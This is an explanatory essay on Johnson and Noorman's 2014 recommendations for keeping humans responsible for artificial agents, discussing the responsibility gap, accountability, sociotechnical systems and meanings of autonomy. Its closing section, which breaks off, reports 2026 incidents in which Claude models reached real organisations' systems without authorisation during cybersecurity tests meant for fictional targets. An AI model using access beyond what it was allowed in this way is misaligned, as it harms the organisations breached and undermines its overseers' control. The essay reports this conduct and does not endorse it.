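# Johnson and Noorman's recommendations for the future development of artificial agents

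## The article, its origin and what it recommends

Artificial agents are computational systems, such as internet bots, robots, drones and self-driving cars, that carry out tasks for people with some independence. In December 2014 the philosopher Deborah G. Johnson and the technology scholar Merel Noorman published *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, a short set of proposals for developing such systems so that human beings stay responsible for what the systems do. The article sets out one overarching principle and four recommendations, intended for nearly everyone involved in the technology, from engineers to journalists.

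Johnson then held a named chair in applied ethics at the University of Virginia's engineering school. Noorman was a postdoctoral researcher in Amsterdam, in a digital humanities group of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* fills pages 22 to 28 of volume 33, issue 4, of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, a periodical of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The magazine ran it as a "Commentary", which fits because it reports no experiment or survey and gives only a paragraph or two to several points that Johnson and Noorman had argued at length elsewhere. The website Technology and Society posted the full text on 29 June 2017.

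### Agents, responsibility and accountability

Johnson and Noorman call a system an "artificial agent" if it can operate autonomously "at some level or to some degree". It is an agent because people deploy it to do things on their behalf, and artificial because a machine now does work that humans used to do. Some artificial agents are pure software, like bots and search engines. Others are physical machines with built-in computational decision-making, like robots, autonomous cars and unmanned aerial vehicles (drones). In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, a companion paper from the same research project, Johnson (2014) defines artificial agents more briefly as computational devices that perform tasks for humans "without immediate, direct human control or intervention".

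This definition is broad and sets no threshold, so it covers both search engines and armed drones. The tasks often involve learning, but they do not have to. Johnson and Noorman do not discuss agents built on large language models, which came later, but the definition would easily cover them.

The article uses "responsible" in both a backward-looking and a forward-looking sense. The first concerns who was at fault for an accident and who should answer for it, while the second concerns what duties someone has from now on. Noorman separates the two in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), and recounts a case from the computer ethicist Gotterbarn in which the difference matters. A programmer assigned to write code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole did so without considering the room in which the device would stand. A technician later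 set the device to tabletop height without realising that a patient was underneath, and it crushed the patient to death. If people only look back for a culprit, the programmer can reply that the program did what the assignment asked and that somebody else was operating the machine. Gotterbarn argues that the programmer had a duty to consider such contingencies beforehand, whether or not anyone would later assign blame or the law required it.

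Accountability joins the two directions, and Johnson takes it to be the kind of responsibility at issue with artificial agents. She borrows her definition from a 2007 paper by Bovens, who describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be the public at large, a community or a single person. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Both sides must believe that the actor owes the forum an account. Johnson gives the example of licensed engineers, who are legally liable for the drawings they sign. The public also expects engineers to answer for their work, partly because the profession has encouraged that expectation through its codes of conduct.

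Accountability in this sense is broader than legal liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that accountability applies to everyone who contributed, whereas people tend to stop looking for who is liable once they find someone to pay, and the other contributors escape responsibility. Bovens's definition also does not require that the actor controlled the outcome, so a company can owe the public an explanation for an event that none of its employees could have controlled.

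Johnson and Noorman were responding to writers who worried about losing control of machines. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a machine that changes its own rules as it operates can escape the control of its makers. Nobody could then fairly be held responsible for what it does, a problem he called the responsibility gap. Johnson and Noorman reply that such a gap would result from human decisions to deploy these machines. They think the worry distracts from the more urgent work of dividing tasks well between people and machines, giving suitable responsibilities to the people in the system, and building the social practices that support both. Their recommendations cover all artificial agents, not just the learning machines that Matthias wrote about.

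### The principle and the four recommendations

The overarching principle is that responsibility for the behavior of artificial agents resides with human beings. The authors want people to recognise it explicitly and publicly, and to let it guide development. Put plainly, the four recommendations are these:

1. People should understand an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system, meaning a combination of artifacts and social practices that together accomplish a task.
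2. People should deal with questions of responsibility while the technology is still in the early stages of development.
3. Anyone who makes a claim about the autonomy of an artificial agent should specify carefully and explicitly what the claim means.
4. People should approach questions of responsibility by thinking about responsibility practices, the established ways in which a community understands, evaluates and distributes responsibility.

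Most of this advice concerns how to think and speak. Only Recommendation 2 sets a time for doing something, and Johnson and Noorman don't specify what should be done. They regard the four recommendations as a single framework in which each depends on the others. For example, an engineering team that starts early (Recommendation 2) but sees only software will overlook the hospital that has to train its staff to work beside the robot. The team needs the wider view of Recommendation 1 to bring that hospital into the discussion.

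### From the workshop to the printed article

The recommendations came out of "Ethics for Developing Technologies: An Analysis of Artificial Agent Technology", a project funded by the US National Science Foundation. Johnson and Noorman presented a draft on 24 and 25 January 2013 at a University of Virginia workshop called "Anticipatory Ethics, Responsibility and Artificial Agents". They revised it after hearing comments from the audience, a small group of experts in robotics, computer science, philosophy, ethics, law and policy. They do not report what the experts objected to or which passages changed, so the consultation gives the final text less authority than it might have.

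The commentary takes much of its reasoning from several longer papers. Recommendation 4 rests on Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), which argues that the people involved with military robots settle by continuing negotiation how far humans count as responsible for them. Recommendation 3 refers to Noorman and Johnson's *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, which holds that "autonomy" works as a metaphor in this debate and that people often treat it as a black box. Recommendation 2 draws on an older chapter by Johnson, *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability*, a case study of accountability for increasingly autonomous computer systems. Another piece, *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, appeared in *Military Review* in May 2014. Much of this work is about weapons and soldiers. The commentary applies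 its ideas to autonomous cars, hospital robots and search engines, and in its seven pages mostly assumes that they fit those settings equally well.

A shorter version also appeared in print before the article. *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014) is a three-page conference paper that sets out four "principles". A library record dates it to 23–24 May 2014. Nothing establishes that it was the draft the experts saw. The conference was sixteen months after the workshop, and Johnson and Noorman mention neither the workshop nor the experts in the paper. Its wording could date from before or after the revision.

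The two versions differ most in the standing they give to human responsibility. In the conference paper, Johnson and Noorman's "starting place" is that people are responsible for what machines do and always ought to be. They offer the four principles as ways to prevent a future in which people think otherwise. In the article, human responsibility becomes the overarching principle, which "precedes and permeates" the recommendations. Johnson and Noorman now want readers not just to accept this idea as a premise but to acknowledge it publicly and follow it when building artificial agents. They also support it by quoting Mamdani and Pitt, two researchers on software agents, who held in 2000 that an agent's owner assumes responsibility for everything the agent might do while acting on its own as the owner's surrogate.

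In May, the third recommendation was that speakers always put claims about what artificial agents can do "in a particular context". By December, it was that they specify claims about autonomy "judiciously and explicitly". The new heading suits the text beneath it better, because nearly all of that passage in the conference paper was already about the different meanings of "autonomy". It is also more demanding, since a speaker can mention a context and still leave the key word vague. But it is narrower. A manufacturer's claim that a drone can tell a soldier from a farmer is about capability, and it could badly mislead the public without including the word "autonomous". The May version plainly covers that claim, while the December version covers it only on a generous reading.

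The remaining changes are small. The article drops the conference paper's explanation of "artifacts" as "material objects", which was awkward for bots that consist of software. It also adds the hospital robot and a review of earlier proposals. Johnson and Noorman now write mainly for readers outside engineering, whom the conference paper addressed as "other actors" after engineers and computer scientists.

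### Earlier proposals and the intended audience

Johnson and Noorman review the many existing recommendations on responsibility and machines before offering their own. The most similar is a set of rules for "moral responsibility for computing artifacts", developed by a group led by the computer ethicist Keith Miller. Under those rules, the people who design, develop and deploy a computing artifact share responsibility for it. They act responsibly only if they take account of the sociotechnical systems around the artifact, and they must not deceive users about the artifact or its foreseeable effects.

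In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of responsible robotics as alternatives to the laws that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Their first law binds the person who deploys a robot rather than the robot itself, and forbids deployment unless the human–robot work system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They also wanted robots to be responsive to humans.

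Other researchers focused on the design of the machine. In 1994 Weld and Etzioni proposed programming software agents to avoid doing harm. Later, researchers in machine ethics tried to build ethical principles into software, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed programs to keep military robots within the rules of engagement. Arkin argued, in Johnson's summary, that a properly programmed robot might behave more ethically than a soldier in some combat situations because it has no drive to preserve itself, can use more information more quickly, and has no emotions to cloud its judgment. Mary Cummings pursued a different line of design work, which left the ethical decisions with people and shaped the system so that its operators could act responsibly.

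Some scholars examined how legal frameworks might adapt to robots. Others, together with non-governmental organizations such as Human Rights Watch, called for strict regulation of military robots or for a ban on developing agents that take humans out of the decision-making loop.

Johnson and Noorman say that their recommendations differ from all of these in addressing policy makers, managers, financiers, manufacturing companies, journalists and the public as well as developers and users. They address this wider audience because they think many people's decisions together shape an artifact and the social practices around it, so advice to engineers alone reaches only some of those people. They think that even a well-designed machine that encourages its users to behave responsibly still needs social practices that help people recognise and fulfil their responsibilities.

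Johnson and Noorman's claim to address a different audience holds up. Miller's rules are addressed to those who design, develop and deploy, Murphy and Woods's work is aimed at much the same people, and a ban is a matter for governments. In substance, the recommendations differ less from earlier ones than Johnson and Noorman suggest. Miller's group had already asked people to consider the sociotechnical system and placed responsibility with humans.

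Addressing such a wide audience also makes the recommendations less specific. All four are in the passive: agents "should be understood" in a certain way, issues "should be addressed", claims "should be" specified. They don't name who should do these things, which is an odd omission in a text about assigning responsibility. Johnson and Noorman acknowledge that the recommendations are broad and imply different behavior for different people. They say, for example, that engineers and developers should look beyond technical specifications and imagine how users will interact with the technology, and that journalists and policy makers should be critical of abstract visions of the future. They name financiers among their readers but give them no task. Someone who deploys a robot can check whether the work system meets the standards in Murphy and Woods's first law. It is harder to say what would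 count as failing to follow one of Johnson and Noorman's recommendations, except perhaps the one on claims about autonomy.

There is little evidence of whether the article reached its intended readers, but what is available suggests a small scholarly readership. Tilburg University's page for the article shows an undated count of two citations in Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and no newer count appears to be public. The same page dates publication to January 2014, eleven months before the date printed in the magazine. Citation counts would not include managers or journalists who acted on the article, so it may have influenced them, but there is no positive evidence that it did. Noorman's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, substantially revised in February 2023, has a long bibliography that includes the paper on responsibility practices but not this article.

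## Why humans remain responsible for machines that learn

Johnson and Noorman's overarching principle is mainly a reply to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. How well it answers him depends on the details of his argument and on whether "responsible" means deserving blame or owing an explanation.

### Matthias and the loss of control

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias explains that people usually hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible for what it does when it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it has a flaw. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is. Matthias thinks the difference lies in control. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do.

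Learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument runs like this:

1. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are operating.
2. Nobody then has enough control over what such a machine does, or enough foresight of it, to take responsibility for it.
3. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Critics call this premise the control requirement.
4. People therefore cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for some of the things these machines do.

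Matthias spends most of the paper on the loss of control. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement and can trace every error. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. A system that uses reinforcement learning keeps learning by trial and error while it works, so it has to make mistakes to improve. Human supervision often can't make up for this, because some machines work too fast for a person to follow and others, such as a system that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote rural area, are meant for places without experts.

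One of his examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay.

Matthias adds that society cannot realistically give up learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks like traffic control and planetary exploration. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. But he worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

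He answers two possible replies in footnotes. The first is that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, which he calls "a different point". The second is that the manufacturer might know that 97% of its elevators run within 1% of their best performance. He says this doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. Johnson and Noorman's answer depends on taking both replies more seriously than he does.

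### Sparrow's argument about weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects them all.

The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. And if the weapon makes its own choices, holding the programmers responsible would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. Sparrow accepts that commanding officers are responsible for existing weapons, just as they answer for artillery shells that land off target, but thinks this becomes less fair the more a weapon chooses its own targets. The machine itself could be held responsible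 only if people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to be responsible themselves. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because this is the least that people owe to their enemies and to the families of the dead. He concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons. Matthias had reached nearly the opposite practical conclusion, that people will go on using learning machines and must change their moral and legal practices to cope.

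Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose makers cannot predict its behavior, while Sparrow's requires a stronger kind of autonomy, in which a weapon acts for its own reasons. Sparrow himself says that a weapon that was merely unpredictable would be much like ordinary artillery.

### The decision to deploy

In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, Johnson and Noorman grant that people may be unable to control a learning agent directly or fully predict what it will do. But they deny that this creates a responsibility gap, because people still have to decide whether the agent is reliable and safe enough for its task. In their view, a gap would arise only if people chose both to trust the learning algorithm and to do without social practices that assign responsibility to human decision makers, and the machine's complexity does not force them to make either choice.

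This shifts attention from the moment the elevator strands the executive to the decision to install it. The manufacturer cannot foresee the particular delay, but can know roughly how often delays will happen and how bad they will be, which is what people normally consider when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Matthias is right that a failure rate does not explain a particular failure, but it is a good basis for asking why someone installed the elevator.

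Johnson makes the fuller case in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* She draws on science and technology studies, whose researchers see technologies as things that could have developed differently, because engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers, the media and the public push their design in different directions. She points to a 2012 US Department of Defense publication suggesting that future military development would focus less on robot autonomy and more on robots that support human decisions. In her view, people can design artificial agents to be opaque, or transparent and well within human control, or a mixture of the two.

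Johnson then separates the decision to put an incomprehensible and uncontrollable machine into operation from the decision to accept an arrangement in which no human is responsible for what it does. People could make the first and refuse the second, for example by letting a company sell a learning machine only if the company agrees to answer for whatever the machine does. This seems to be the strongest part of her case, because the argument holds even if she is wrong about how freely people can steer technology.

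Johnson is less fair to her opponents when she says that they seem to think technology develops by a logic of its own. Sparrow expects fully autonomous weapons because of military competition. Once one country can deploy weapons that work without human oversight, he argues, every other country has a powerful incentive to do the same. Matthias's reason is partly that most citizens would not accept leaving the tasks undone. Both are claims about what people will choose under pressure. Johnson can reply that these are still human choices, but an outcome that depends on many people's choices may be impossible for any single person, company or government to prevent.

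Johnson's argument also shows only that a responsibility gap is avoidable. If a company releases a learning machine in a country with no law or custom about who is responsible for it, and the machine injures someone, it doesn't help the injured person that people could have arranged things differently. Johnson concedes that a gap may occur, but insists that human choices would cause it. The people who made those choices would be responsible for leaving the gap open, which is different from being responsible for the injury.

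### Responsibility without control

A more direct reply to Matthias is to reject the control requirement. Johnson reports that Santoro and colleagues did so in 2008, arguing that people already have ways of assigning responsibility that don't depend on control. Her example is strict liability, under which someone can be legally liable for harm without being at fault. Nagenborg and colleagues argued in the same year that engineers' profession makes them responsible for dangerous products, including machines they can't control. Asaro found further precedents in product liability and in the law on liability for another person's acts.

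These examples are more effective against Matthias's legal claim than his moral one, though he treats legal and moral responsibility together for most of his paper. Strict liability shows that the law can make someone pay when a learning machine causes harm. But a court can order a blameless company to pay, so liability does not show that anyone deserves blame. The examples are even less effective against Sparrow's argument, which concerns punishing war criminals, because compensation does not identify anyone it would be fair to punish.

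*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives the example of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car at that moment but is still responsible, because they knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car and the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. They can't know when an accident will happen, but they can and should know what kinds of accident are possible.

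The driver in the example had control earlier, when deciding whether to get into the car, and the driver's responsibility seems to depend on that. So the example doesn't really refute the control requirement, though it does show that responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of the accident. That is enough for Johnson and Noorman, since people also control the earlier decision to deploy a machine. But, as they admit, it leaves a possible gap when the harm is of a kind that nobody could have foreseen.

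Mamdani and Pitt's idea that an agent's owner assumes responsibility for it suggests another way to make responsibility fair. An owner who agrees to this in advance can hardly complain later that the agent did something unexpected. But the owner may be the person who understands the agent least, and may have had little real choice about the terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar danger, which Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the public blames an accident on the nearest human operator, who had very limited control. If some human must always be held responsible, people can easily choose the wrong one. The control requirement, despite its problems, gives some protection against that.

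### How much people need to understand

Johnson and Noorman also say that "at some level, humans will understand" how learning agents operate. This is true but not very informative, because engineers can know how they trained a neural network without knowing how it arrives at a particular answer. Matthias had this lack of knowledge in mind.

Matthias's claim that people cannot look at the information stored inside a network now seems too strong, because researchers have developed tools for reading some of it. But they still cannot fully explain how a large network arrives at its answers, so people are deploying systems that even their makers only partly understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computer systems in general have become incomprehensible to any single programmer.

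Johnson and Noorman can reply that humans still decide whether to deploy the machine. A company that knows how little it understands its product has more to explain if it sells the product anyway. This is a good answer when the company knew, or should have known, that its understanding was poor. But poor understanding also makes it more likely that any harm will be of a kind nobody thought of, and in that case the epileptic driver is no longer a good comparison.

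### The principle as a norm

Johnson's own paper shows that the principle that responsibility "resides with" human beings is a norm, although its wording makes it sound like a statement of fact. She says that people in the future might accept that no human is responsible, expect robots to explain their own behavior, or hold manufacturers accountable. She objects to the claim that the nature of the technology could make human responsibility impossible, but she does not think that the idea of a technology for which nobody can be responsible is incoherent.

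So she needs a reason to prefer human responsibility, and her reason is that it keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe and reliable. This practical reason is plausible, because a developer who expects to answer for accidents has a motive to prevent them. But it supports holding people responsible only where they can do something about the danger, even if only by keeping the product off the market. Pressure on a hospital orderly who was merely standing next to a faulty robot would do little for safety.

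*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* questions whether prevention requires responsibility. If an algorithm ignores every job application from a woman, a programmer may be able to correct it even if nobody is a candidate for punishment. This may well be true of a single repair, but somebody has to look for the fault, pay for the repair and perhaps withdraw the system in the meantime, and companies don't always do these things unprompted. Johnson's argument from prevention therefore still holds, although it supports a duty to answer and to act more clearly than it supports blame. Whether such a duty exists before a community has practices for enforcing it is a separate question.

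### Holding machines accountable

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents can themselves be accountable without being responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compare such agents to dogs, which can do good or harm and which people correct without thinking them morally responsible. They count a system as an agent if, at a suitable level of description, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. In their view, when such a system behaves badly, people can modify or delete it without always having to find a human to blame.

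Johnson replied in 2006 that computers have no mental states or freely chosen purposes, and that treating them as independent moral agents draws attention away from the people who make and use them. The definition of accountability she later took from Bovens suggests another reply. Deleting a program may stop the harm, but it doesn't give the victims an explanation, and somebody still has to decide to delete it. Floridi and Sanders describe a useful way to correct machines, but it doesn't settle who should have corrected this one sooner.

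Thomas Hellström went further in 2013, arguing that advanced learning will make it more reasonable to assign responsibility to robots, because they could respond to praise and blame. Johnson objects that Hellström is treating this response as if it were reinforcement learning. She thinks he shows only that people will be inclined to treat robots as responsible, not that they should.

In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) also proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, which avoids the question of whether they have minds. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That puts him closer to Johnson and Noorman than his 2004 paper would suggest, at least about where to look for a remedy.

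### Control gaps and abundant responsibility

Two papers from 2024 agree with Johnson and Noorman that the responsibility gap is the wrong problem, but they differ on what the right one is.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. On their definition, a gap exists when blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible, so the two halves of the definition contradict each other. This argument has little force against Matthias, who says that blaming anyone in his cases would be unjust and never claims that blame is fitting.

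Their positive proposal is more useful. They call the designers, manufacturers and regulators behind a machine its "enablers", and argue that enablers can be indirectly to blame for harm that no operator caused. The underlying problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Such a machine exposes people to unacceptable risk, much as a drunk driver does, even if no accident happens. Enablers have a duty to close the gap. They can make the machine respond better to moral reasons, give its operators meaningful control, add safety barriers, or restrict where it operates, such as by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

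Johnson and Noorman's principle holds humans responsible for a delivery drone, but it does not specify what the drone's makers must do before it flies. A duty to close control gaps gives them at least a starting point. The duty also explains why releasing a dangerous machine is wrong even when someone has promised to pay for the damage.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks there is too much responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, even if he can only say that he took every care and it was not enough.

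Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both Carol and Dan have to answer for it, and so may testers, regulators and many others. It is impractical to hold all of them answerable, but arbitrary to pick out a few.

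Of these arguments, Kiener's best supports the principle because it explains why people who lacked control, and who may not deserve blame, still owe the victims an answer. It also fits the accountability Johnson had in mind. Critics can object that blame is still missing, and Kiener replies that a fair system of answering would leave little need for it, except where an inquiry finds that someone was at fault. That may satisfy the family of someone killed by a self-driving car, but it seems less likely to satisfy the families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, who would hear from many careful people and see nobody punished.

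## How artificial agents should be described: sociotechnical systems and kinds of autonomy

Johnson and Noorman think that poor descriptions of a machine often lead people to overlook the many others who can owe an explanation for what it did. They therefore recommend describing an artificial agent as a whole system of machines and human activity (Recommendation 1) and saying exactly what is meant by calling it autonomous (Recommendation 3).

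### Software and its surroundings

In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, Johnson and Noorman use an internet bot to show what belongs to a sociotechnical system. The program is the artifact, and the rest of the system includes the operators who keep the internet running and the users who receive the bot's results. Without the rest of the system, they write, the software has "no functionality, no meaning, no effect".

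Taken literally, that is an overstatement. An engineer can learn a good deal about a navigation program's faults by running it in a laboratory, and those faults will remain when a hospital buys it. But whether a fault hurts anyone depends on the surroundings. Even a program without faults can be dangerous in the wrong place, as in Gotterbarn's case of the X-ray device that crushed a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people often use technologies in ways their designers did not foresee, so the same program can become part of very different systems.

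Johnson and Noorman also give the example of the autonomous car, which needs roads, stop lights and petrol pumps. Engineers watch how it behaves during development and adjust it, and people decide when it is safe enough to sell. On the road it also relies on traffic law and the habits of human drivers. For instance, a car that always gives way will get across a busy junction only if other drivers take turns. If it gets stuck, an investigator who examines only the algorithm may find nothing wrong.

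### The hospital robot

Johnson and Noorman discuss one example in more detail, a hospital robot that delivers telemedicine, which is care from a clinician who is somewhere else. The robot finds its own way around the hospital among employees, patients and visitors.

Most people would think of the robot's developers and operators as responsible for it. The developers must make sure that it meets its technical specifications and does not endanger anyone, and the operators must use it as intended. Johnson and Noorman add the engineers on the design team, who had to see that the robot was adequately tested. The hospital representatives who bought it had to check that it would not conflict with the hospital's other procedures, and the hospital has to train the people who operate and maintain it. Johnson and Noorman also mention the people who decide when and where to use such machines and those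 who monitor and maintain them. They don't spell out the maintainers' duties, which presumably include keeping the robot in the condition in which the engineers tested it.

Suppose the robot stops in a corridor because someone has crossed its path, and it blocks a team running to a patient whose heart has stopped. The purchasers could have asked about emergency routes, and the hospital could have trained its staff to push the robot aside. They can still do these things before it happens again. Anyone who considers only the software, which worked as specified, and the operator, who did nothing wrong, would call the incident bad luck.

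### Many hands and unclear boundaries

One objection is that a longer list of people makes it harder to hold anyone to account, because it is difficult to determine who was responsible for what when many people contributed to an outcome. Scholars call this the problem of many hands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Each failing might not have been fatal on its own.

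Johnson accepts that modern technologies involve many hands, and replies that each actor is accountable for their own contribution. After an accident, people can ask whether the design was adequate, the parts met their specifications, the instructions were clear and the users followed them. This is a good answer to the charge that Recommendation 1 makes the many-hands problem worse. The people who tested the Therac-25 contributed to the overdoses whether or not anyone listed them, and omitting them would only have let them avoid being asked about their contribution.

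Johnson's reply works less well when the contributions affect one another. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had become used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. Ignoring the warning was her contribution, but the people who designed the messages had in effect taught her to do it, so her share of the responsibility is unclear. Johnson also doesn't say who should check that everyone's contributions are safe together. In the hospital, the purchaser might do this, but only if someone assigns them the job.

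*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) formalizes a similar worry. Systems of accountability usually assume that every serious outcome has at least one identifiable agent who was involved enough, and knew enough, to bear meaningful responsibility. The paper proves, within a formal model of humans and AI systems acting together, that this assumption fails once the AI's autonomy passes a certain threshold. If the model fits real systems, some outcomes will have no one person who can answer for the whole. Johnson does not need such a person, because she thinks a tester can owe an account of the testing without knowing much about the rest. But several partial accounts may still fail to explain why the harm happened, which is usually what the victims want to know.

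It is also unclear where a sociotechnical system ends. A bot cannot work without the people who maintain the internet, but it cannot work without the electricity company either, and nobody would ask that company to explain the bot's mistakes. Johnson and Noorman can leave their list of responsible people open-ended, but lawmakers have to decide whom to include. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses a group that the European Union's AI Act seems wrong to leave out: the outside companies that develop or maintain the tools AI agents often depend on. These companies count neither as providers of general-purpose AI models nor as providers of AI systems, so they fall outside the Act's core categories even when their tools are central to what an agent can do and to its risks.

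A sociotechnical description would at least include the toolmakers. To decide what they owe, people also need something like Kiener's test of whether someone helped cause a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. A toolmaker might meet both conditions, but the electricity company would not.

### What "autonomous" can mean

Recommendation 3 is about a single word. According to Johnson and Noorman, computer scientists use "autonomy" for at least three different things:

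- **High-level automation**, in which a machine carries out a complicated procedure without a person directing each step.
- **Navigation by an internal model**, in which a machine finds its way using a representation of its surroundings.
- **Responsiveness**, in which sensors provide input and the machine reacts as its programmers intended. Even a thermostat is autonomous in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more demanding use of the term, in which a system independently performs complex tasks in unpredictable environments for long periods. This use fits present-day AI agents better than the other three. All four are kinds of machine autonomy, which is different from moral autonomy, the capacity for free and intentional action that philosophers connect with being responsible.

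Johnson and Noorman warn that people who confuse the two draw unjustified conclusions about responsibility. The mistaken argument runs roughly like this:

1. This machine is autonomous.
2. Anything autonomous acts freely and intentionally, and so is responsible for what it does.
3. This machine is therefore responsible for what it does, and the people around it are less responsible.

Step 1 is true of many machines if "autonomous" means machine autonomy, but step 2 is plausible only if it means moral autonomy. Proving that a machine has the first kind of autonomy does not prove that it has the second. Step 3's claim about people is also flawed because it assumes that any responsibility assigned to the machine reduces the responsibility of humans. An employer who gives a dangerous order can be fully responsible for the result even if the employee who obeyed is responsible too.

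In their work on military robots, Noorman and Johnson trace the confusion to people who treat autonomy as a black box. They think the questions about responsibility change significantly once people examine how designers understand and build autonomy. In 2012, for example, a task force of the US Defense Science Board defined autonomy as a capability that lets a system's action be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Somebody has to program those boundaries, so it makes sense to ask who chose them and who tested them.

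Noorman and Johnson make an exception for Matthias because he specified the kinds of programming he had in mind. His argument for a responsibility gap depends on whether people can predict and control a machine, so clarifying the word "autonomy" does not answer it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a practical case for holding machines accountable. Responsibility for AI agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force, and some agents may have no human operator. When an AI could cause significant harm, the paper recommends developing ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or an associated party, such as its owner "if one can be found". Because the case is practical, objecting that the AI lacks free will doesn't answer it. Johnson and Noorman could reply that somebody released the agent, and that it would be better to make such people easier to trace. That is sensible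 advice for future agents, but it doesn't help with one whose owner has already disappeared.

### Operators and drivers

When Johnson and Noorman wrote, people were calling the latest drones autonomous because they could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by themselves. As they point out, this is very different from choosing targets in combat. A drone that can take off, land and fly between waypoints without help under "normal conditions" may also still need an operator to monitor it when conditions are irregular. She can do this responsibly only if she is continuously aware of the aircraft's status and understands it. A commander who knows only that the drone is "autonomous" might give her several other jobs at once, and then blame her for a crash she had no real chance of preventing.

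The word "autonomous" also causes trouble for lawmakers, because an "autonomous car" may be a driverless car or an ordinary car that can park itself. The law can require the driver of a self-parking car to keep watching. A driverless car has no driver, so lawmakers must give that duty to someone else or decide that nobody needs it. A single rule for "autonomous cars" would probably suit one of the two kinds badly.

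What people believe about a machine also affects how they behave around it. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains did not dispute the mistake because they thought the *Vincennes*'s sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. The captains overestimated what the system could do, and free will was not at issue. This is a reason to prefer the conference paper's broader wording, which also covered claims about capability.

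A claim that followed Recommendation 3 would state the task, the conditions and what people still have to do. For example, a manufacturer might say that a drone lands itself in normal weather while an operator watches and is ready to take over. Johnson and Noorman recognise that developers may have an incentive to exaggerate when presenting a technology to funders and the public. The recommendation does not remove that incentive, but buyers and journalists can use it to ask what a system does, under what conditions and with what human involvement.

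### The Claude incidents of 2026

Both recommendations can be applied to events in 2026 involving machines that Johnson and Noorman did not discuss. The AI company Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that called for them to break into fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did.

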